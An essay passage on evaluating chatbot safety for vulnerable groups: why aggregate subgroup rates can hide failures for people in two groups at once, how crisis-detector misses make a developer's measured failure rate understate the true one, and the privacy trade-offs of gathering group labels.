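Whoever defines the groups largely decides what a test can find. A company could combine 10-year-olds with 17-year-olds, report one figure for minors and never learn that the younger ones fare much worse. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) calls for the people affected by a system to help build and check the argument that the system is acceptable, including whether the remaining risk is shared fairly. Wheelchair users might point out that a detector needs testing on people sitting down. Small children and people in a psychotic episode can't easily take part, so parents, former patients and clinicians would have to speak for them.

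Testing each group separately can still miss people who belong to two. Suppose a chatbot fails in 10 per cent of 100 conversations with teenagers in crisis, but in only 0.1 per cent of the 9,900 with other teenagers and the 900 with adults in crisis. The failure rate is then about 0.2 per cent for all teenagers and 1.1 per cent for everyone in crisis. Both groups would meet a limit of 2 per cent, even though the rate for teenagers in crisis is five times that limit.

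Testing every combination of characteristics soon becomes impossible, because ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 groups, most of them tiny. It is more practical to test the few combinations that clinicians or road safety researchers have reason to worry about, and to search records of actual harm for others.

Vulnerability that comes and goes is harder still to measure, because a list of vulnerable users would be out of date within days. Classifying conversations makes more sense than classifying people, but the measurement then depends on how well the developer can recognise a crisis. Suppose the detector in the earlier example correctly flags 800 of 1,000 people at risk, misses 200 and wrongly flags 999 others. Suppose also that the chatbot gives a dangerous reply to 1 per cent of the people correctly flagged, to 10 per cent of those missed, and to nobody else. The rate among the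 people flagged is 8 in 1,799, or about 0.4 per cent, while the rate among those really at risk is 28 in 1,000, or 2.8 per cent. The developer's figure would be less than a sixth of the true one, because the people the detector misses are also the most likely to get a dangerous reply. To discover this, clinicians would need to read a very large random sample of unflagged conversations, since only about 1 in 5,000 would come from someone at risk.

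All of this requires someone to find out who is suicidal, disabled or under age. Age checks already require some adults to hand over identity documents, and a record of mental health crises would be far more damaging if it leaked. A developer can avoid collecting some of this information, because group DRO requires group labels for the training examples but not for the finished model's users. Volunteers, actors and simulated users could supply labelled conversations for training and testing, so the company wouldn't have to label everyone else. However, volunteers may be less ill or more trusting than people who don't take part, and simulated users can't show whether real users come to harm after a conversation ends. Measuring how often that happens would require linking chat logs to medical records. An independent body could do this with users' consent and give the developer only the totals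 for each group.
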